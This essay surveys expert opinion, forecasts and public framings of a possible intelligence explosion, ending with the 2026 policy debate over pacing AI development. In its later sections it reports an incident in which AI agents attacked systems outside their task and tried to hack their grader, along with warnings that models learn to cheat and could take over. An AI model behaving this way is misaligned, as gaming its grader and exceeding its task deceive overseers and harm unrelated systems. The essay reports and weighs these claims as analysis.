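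Each side had an explanation for the other's bias. Company researchers found academics poorly informed, though they acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that investors reward companies for big promises, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. In a discussion of product releases, a startup founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year.

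These explanations are probably all partly true. Believers choosing to join the companies would make the two groups disagree even if nobody learned anything by working there. Former employees offer a rough test, because they have seen the work from inside but no longer work for the company. The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was, which suggests that seeing the work from inside does not lead everyone to the same view. But four is a very small sample, and some may have left because they already had doubts.

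First-hand experience is good evidence that progress has been fast but weaker evidence of an explosion, since steady exponential growth would have impressed insiders too. Academics' scepticism is also weaker evidence if they express it to protect their careers.

Some participants did not fit the divide between laboratories and universities. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement. Some of the disagreement may also be geographical, between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. A professor in China reported that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about profitable applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom.

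Company staff have since become more outspoken. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. But 267 of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some company staff do not feel entirely free to discuss the subject in public.

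### Academic opinion before and since

Academics were already divided in 2012, when Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper. Four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. These numbers are approximate and leave one commentary unclassified. Of the eight AI researchers who contributed, three endorsed the claim, three leaned towards it and two were wholly sceptical.

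The tally shows that there were informed academics on both sides, but not what most academics thought, because people who write for a symposium on the singularity are more likely than their colleagues to find it interesting. Only three of the seven complete sceptics engaged with Chalmers's argument in detail, so their number is a poor measure of how strong the objections were.

A panel of the main American AI society was much less sympathetic. In a 2012 report that Eric Horvitz co-wrote, the panel complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" (quoted in Thorstad). In September 2026, Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, was one of 22 authors of a paper about such an outcome, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the 22 gave a university affiliation, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey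 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Others came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The paper calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argues that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Its signatories include prominent academics and company researchers, so at least some people in both groups now agree on these points. However, nearly all of the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed had already accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible. They differed from the companies mainly over how likely an explosion was. The paper cannot show whether that gap has closed, because its signatories are people who agree with it.

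### What would change their minds

Participants in 22 of the interviews named milestones or other evidence that would considerably change their views. Eight mentioned coding ability, and five wanted to see AI do some research by itself, even unreliably. One company researcher assumed that METR's time horizons would keep doubling every four months and estimated that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which would put it in the spring of 2027.

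| Milestone | Who suggested it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour time horizon | Company researcher | Unclear, since METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | Probably met; Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026 |
| Tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity | Nonprofit researcher | Anthropic's staff report more than this, but only informally |
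| A new training method that works on a 30-billion-parameter model | PhD student | Models failed a similar test by Epoch AI |
| Good judgement of ideas in unfamiliar fields | Industry researcher | Partly met; Chan and colleagues say AI sometimes predicts better than experts which ideas will work |

Other suggestions are harder to score. One company researcher would take notice if nobody could understand how a leading model works, or if it stopped reasoning in a form people can read. A forecasting researcher would watch for companies keeping their most advanced systems to themselves. A startup founder would look for AI to become more evenly capable, because an AI that is bad at one necessary part of research will get stuck on that part.

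AI has probably passed some of these milestones in just over a year, yet the disagreement continues. Most of the milestones test whether AI can do research or help researchers, and few would show that the gains compound.

### The AI Impacts surveys

We can learn from interviews why people hold their views, but we need a survey to find out how common those views are. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant saw one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

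The first question set out an argument. If AI systems do "nearly all research and development", then better AI will "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Participants rated how likely it was that the argument is "broadly correct". The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

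| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was "about even" in all three years, with 232, 386 and 299 people answering. It also notes that a majority chose "about even" or higher. In 2023, however, 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, while 47% thought it more likely wrong. These figures fit well with Thorstad's description of believers as a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers.

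The other two questions asked participants to assume that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median participant in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the figures were 10% and 60%.

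These opinions hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, which is surprising because researchers' predictions of when AI would arrive changed a great deal. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Rapid progress seems to have changed their minds about when the process might start, but not about what would follow.

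### What the wording does to the answers

The argument in the first question is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, so someone who gives this a 10% chance could reasonably call the argument correct. The argument is also about technology in general, so a person might accept it without expecting superintelligence, or might expect superintelligence but think it would take decades to change the rest of technology.

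Other parts of the survey show how much wording can matter. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how respondents reacted to the two descriptions.

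The answers about extinction are even harder to reconcile. Respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways it could happen. The two medians are inconsistent, though no individual contradicted themselves because different people answered each version. AI Impacts did not test alternative wordings of the explosion argument, so nobody knows how much the wording affects those answers.

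Low response rates are a more familiar worry. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part in its 2023 survey and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. This seems to have made little difference to the answers to at least one question. About 58% of all participants gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction a chance of 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations.

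Self-selection can have much larger effects in other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. People who attend a talk on AI risk are clearly not typical, though the altered wording and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

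The 2023 survey took place before companies released the first reasoning models, and well before AI wrote most of their code. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Newer forecasts

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by how much extra computing power would have produced the same improvement with the old methods. The median estimate of the chance of this threefold acceleration was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

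Participants then made forecasts on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. The two groups' forecasts for the pace of progress were therefore closer under this assumption than without it. The groups still disagreed strongly about how a tenfold acceleration would affect society.

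The pilot had only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless relies on this pilot for its figures on whether automated research could dramatically accelerate progress. Participants at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how likely such acceleration was, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

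The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger panel that includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most experts expected much slower progress than AI company leaders do. That fits the divide in the interviews, although company leaders have even stronger reasons than their staff to sound optimistic.

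The panel's survey of November and December 2025 covered AI research and an explosion of capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. The test had only 15 problems, so this score meant solving five.

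Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, but horizons would reach that length before the end of 2026 if they kept doubling every four months.

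In the same survey, the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, was 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050. The definitions differ, but the typical date has moved surprisingly little.

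The 2050 figure is a prediction of when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Panellists may expect the panel to recognise an achievement later than they would themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving a question of this kind, and titotal later explained the error in detail.

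*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Concern seems to have grown, although the questions differed and researchers can want a slowdown without believing in an intelligence explosion.

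### How much a majority is worth

Early proponents of an intelligence explosion expected it too soon, while recent expert panels on AI have underestimated its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's abilities will improve slowly, but nobody has a record of successfully predicting intelligence explosions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, warn against treating their participants' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

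Agreement among experts is most valuable when each has separate evidence. Suppose ten researchers each run their own test of a claim, each test is right 70% of the time, and all ten support the claim. Someone who started at even odds should then consider the claim almost 4,800 times as likely to be true as false. If all ten had read the results of the same test, the odds would be only 7 to 3, however many researchers had read it.

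Opinion about an intelligence explosion is much closer to the second case. Interviewees referred to the same METR time horizons, and the survey question presents the argument that respondents judge. Chan and colleagues rely on published estimates of research returns and on growth models that one of them, Tom Davidson, helped to build. Their 22 signatures show that serious people find this work worth acting on, but do not make the estimates more precise.

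Experts can add most where they know something that others do not. A company researcher knows from experience how often a project waits for computing power, and how many of last year's promising ideas failed when the team tried them on a larger model. But a researcher who predicts an explosion has to guess, like everyone else, how hard AI research will be for machines that do not exist yet.

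## How the public debate is framed and who bears the burden of proof

Most people who learn about an intelligence explosion hear the idea called a cult, a trap for clever people, an exaggeration, an emergency or a sales pitch, and never see a growth model or an expert survey. Each description implies who has to prove what, so people often settle much of the question before they look at any evidence.

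### A religion for engineers

In the 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups felt trapped by their bodies and expected to live on in better ones in a transformed world. In the talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said that even atheists can have the comforts of faith if they imagine building a god instead of starting with one. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk.

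The best argument for this framing is the record of similar beliefs. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) concedes that people have long expected the world to change completely in the near future, and that most of them were wrong and often harmed themselves. A listener who knows only that a group expects such a change should assume the group is probably wrong.

MIRI answers that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, yet anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was mistaken. Medicine can heal the sick, even though religion also promises to. Chalmers observes that very few of the theological works that one commentator compared with the singularity contain anything like a machine that designs a better machine. These works resemble the intelligence explosion argument mostly in their conclusion, a godlike being and the end of the old world, and hardly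 at all in their reasoning.

People who call belief in an intelligence explosion religious put the whole burden of proof on the believer. That is a fair starting point, but it doesn't justify ignoring later evidence. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* listed Yudkowsky's views and geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing preposterous things, though people don't judge Collins's work in genetics by his religion.

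### An idea that persuades too easily

Most of Cegłowski's talk is about a different danger, that clever people are especially easy to convince with a long argument. As a young man he drove home at night listening to conspiracy theorists on the radio, and arrived sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He borrows a remedy from an essay by Scott Alexander, who had once found several contradictory alternative histories of the world completely convincing and concluded that he should stop trusting the feeling of being convinced.

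Cegłowski therefore recommends taking an "outside view" as well as an "inside view". He imagines people in robes coming to the door with a proof that a UFO will land in two years. Taking the inside view means examining the proof, while taking the outside view means considering that the people offering it are wearing robes.

On this framing, a good argument counts against the person who offers it. This rule protects people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but someone who followed it strictly could never learn anything surprising by reasoning. MIRI accepts that a crankish appearance is evidence against an idea, but says it should count for little once a listener has heard the arguments and can judge them. Measurements help listeners who can't judge the arguments, because it takes much less expertise to see that programmers finished a task faster with a newer model than to follow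 a chain of six premises.

Cegłowski also made technical objections, some of which have held up better than others. He argued that he could not become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because the brain is too interconnected to have such a part, and he suspected that AI would be just as interconnected. MIRI replied that a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the improvement and restart. He also said that neural networks can't be repeatedly adjusted in this way except by retraining them on more data. Companies still make most of their large gains by retraining, but AI now helps with it. For example, AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training.

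Cegłowski's talk opens with an example that fits poorly with his conclusion. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, which Cegłowski calls a legitimate concern. They calculated whether it could happen even though nobody had ever seen such a fire. They could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has equally reliable laws for AI that could prove the danger or rule it out.

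### A normal technology

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Their best evidence is the delay between a technology's invention and its benefits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and work around the motors, which took about forty years. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why it would escape the delays that slowed earlier technologies.

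The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier inventions. More importantly, it argued that an explosion doesn't require AI to spread through the economy. AI only has to be useful inside the companies that build it, and they aren't slowed down if a hospital takes ten years to change its software. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against sudden changes in employment or medicine, but a weak one against an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they argue that research itself has bottlenecks. Their newsletter has published evidence on this, including the test in which AI agents failed at open-ended projects.

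Later in 2025 the two teams published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI to remain a normal technology as long as it falls well short of people in general ability. They also accepted that a system without those shortcomings would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. This narrows the dispute to whether and when anyone will build such a system.

Slow institutions can also be a reason for alarm, because a slow legislature delays the safeguards as well as the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares such institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

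### An emergency

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems without directly choosing their goals, so a superintelligence built this way would probably have goals that nobody intended. It would be able to achieve those goals, everyone would die as a result, and there would be no second chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of more powerful AI. On this framing, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to build such AI to show in advance that it is safe.

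Scott Alexander, who wrote much of AI 2027, reviewed the book sympathetically but was less certain of disaster. The philosopher William MacAskill found it disappointing, partly because it seemed to assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities without arguing for one. Clara Collier similarly argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the claim that people get only one chance depends on a rapid explosion, which the book hardly defends. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument works without a rapid explosion. El Louadi complains that the book presents extinction as certain when it is at most possible.

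Harms is right that a superintelligence could be dangerous however slowly people arrived at it, but Collier's point affects how certain anyone can be about the danger. If each new system were only slightly more capable than the last, people would have many chances to catch one with bad goals while they could still switch it off, whereas they might have none if a system improved enormously over a few weeks. The book's near certainty is therefore much harder to defend without an intelligence explosion, even though its case for danger doesn't depend on one.

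### Washington in 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. The letter was released on 28 July 2026, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and eventually gathered 1,171 signatures. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although the press understood the letter as a call to slow down, as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) shows. They said it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI would outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

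That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

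At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under its "speed limit", a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

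This satisfied few people who consider the situation an emergency. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the earlier proposal to driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. When he saw the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. If superintelligence were six model generations away, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. In the AI Futures Project's model, the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks.

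Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the starkest warning. According to Forbes Australia, he said at a lecture in Toronto that November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat.

All these warnings mention fast progress or powerful machines, but they do not all depend on an intelligence explosion:

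| Warning | What has to be true | Does it need an explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated research might speed up progress faster than oversight can adapt | No, a large one-off speed-up would be enough |
| Amodei on AI swarms | Agents soon become much more capable but still misbehave | No |
| Amodei's speed limit | AI may soon be able to build its successors without people | No, though the prospect of an explosion makes it more urgent |
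| Christiano | Models that learn to cheat become powerful enough to take control | No, but the three-year date needs very fast progress |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's | No, though their confidence partly depends on a sudden one |

Lawmakers have begun to treat recursive self-improvement as a separate danger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, and that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Hashim and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Amodei objects to treating it as a single point, because companies have used AI for years in small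 ways that improve later models. He calls the extreme case "full" recursive self-improvement and says that AI cannot yet do it. Politicians who are told that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be getting the same information as those who are told that it is still impossible.

### Motives and arguments

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at their word when all three called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, instead described Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules for the industry's own benefit. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relays his description from Axios. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the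 possibility of regulatory capture after quoting the Axios column.

Sacks had made similar accusations before. In September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested somebody had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. By October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders generally, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

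The accusation of self-interest is plausible because a company that warns its product might take over the world is also advertising the product, and it could benefit if regulation keeps out competitors. If audits cost every company $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain this way. The waiting period would fall on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Companies that want friendly regulation usually ask for the opposite. Anthropic also does not always act like a company advertising its own danger,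 since its public report in August gave a lower estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work than the private version did.

People who share the suspicion can draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks opposes requiring government approval for new models. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. El Louadi, drawing on the critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

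The motives of people who warn of an intelligence explosion have no bearing on whether one will happen. AI research would be just as hard if every executive who warned of one had purely selfish reasons, and Good made the argument in 1965 with no AI company to promote. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for a fact. Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's estimate before publication, so readers have good reason to ask what Anthropic gains if people believe the estimate. But the remedy is to let more outsiders see the evidence.

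Sacks also argues, without relying on claims about anyone's motives, that product liability should keep AI companies careful (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under an approval system, a company has to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Liability shifts the legal burden of proof to the injured person, who has to show afterwards that the product caused the harm. Amodei answers that society needs both systems. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it does. A company worth $1.3 trillion, as Hashim and colleagues report Anthropic was when it went public, could perhaps survive a bill for hundreds of billions, but no court can collect damages after human extinction.

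### Extraordinary claims and small probabilities

Sceptics often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Newport makes a similar point in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, saying that he will worry about fences for a Tyrannosaurus once somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs.

The rule makes sense as advice about belief. To reach even odds, someone who thinks an explosion has a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would need evidence that is 99 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is much weaker evidence, because a one-off gain would explain it too. If the speed-up is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not, it should raise that person's estimate from 1% to about 2%.

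Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't tell anyone what probability to start from, and people disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Machines that design ever better machines would be unlike anything in history. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if AI, having passed people at one task after another, stopped improving just as it became good at AI research. Someone who starts by giving an intelligence explosion a 30% chance would reach even odds after seeing evidence that is only about 2.3 times as likely if the explosion will happen as if it won't.

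Chalmers remarked that even a 1% chance of a singularity would justify a hundred people thinking hard about it. He was making a point about what to do, in reply to two commentators who thought that the environment, nuclear war or dependence on the internet deserved the attention instead. He said the world has enough people to think about all of these, with thousands left for the internet and millions for the environment.

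A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes, is larger than the cost. In the made-up examples below, the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Lowest probability at which it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
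| A hundred researchers for ten years | $300 million | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Outside audits of every leading company | $10 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| A worldwide halt for a year | $2 trillion | 20% | 10% |

Someone who is 99% sure there will be no disaster should therefore pay for the researchers and the audits but not for the halt. This person could sign *Pacing the Frontier* without believing in an intelligence explosion. Supporters of the halt have to show that disaster is considerably more likely than this person thinks, or that the halt would work better than the table assumes. They also have to show that the halt would not increase the risk, as it would if a halt in democratic countries mainly let a less careful government take the lead. In that case, a higher probability of disaster would weaken the case for the halt.

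Cegłowski calls this kind of multiplication a "parlor trick", and it can become one. If the loss in the table were a million times larger, because it included everyone who might live in the future, the halt would be worth its cost at a probability of one in ten million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion that precisely, so the size of the stake alone would determine whether to halt. Chalmers's reply does not depend on such extreme numbers. It uses a probability that many researchers consider too low and a cost that one large university department could pay.

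Proponents who offer reassurance also bear a burden of proof. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. If governments need evidence for a claim of danger before acting on it, the same standard should apply to companies that act on a claim of safety.

### What would count against it

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test experimentally with the technology of 2016. El Louadi makes a similar complaint about superintelligence, and about the defence that AI has not yet reached the critical threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predicting how something will end from predicting when, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing how each molecule will move. This is reasonable for ice because people have often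 seen it melt, but applied to superintelligence it leaves a prediction that can't be refuted by a year passing without a disaster.

Cegłowski's version of the complaint is out of date, however, since METR and others now run experiments on whether AI speeds up AI research. Some proponents have also committed themselves to dates:

- Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that AI would make software research five times faster by March 2027.
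- Amodei's 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet end in September 2027.
- Christiano's three years end in November 2029.

The AI 2027 prediction is the easiest to check. Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could" do this, and a company might build one that never tries. Christiano gave a risk, so three years without a takeover would be evidence against his estimate but wouldn't disprove it. If "high" means 50% and a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, that outcome would be about twice as likely on the sceptic's view, so the odds should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about two.

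Sceptics have been less specific, though some have hinted at what would change their minds. El Louadi's case rests on things that had not happened by 2025, such as a bend in the curve of progress, so it should weaken if they happen. METR's findings at Anthropic may already show such a bend. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named a milestone when asked. Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled with anything much beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true. He also wanted to see that AI was close to building cutting-edge systems on its own, but "close" has no fixed threshold, so a sceptic can keep moving it as easily as a proponent can move the critical point.
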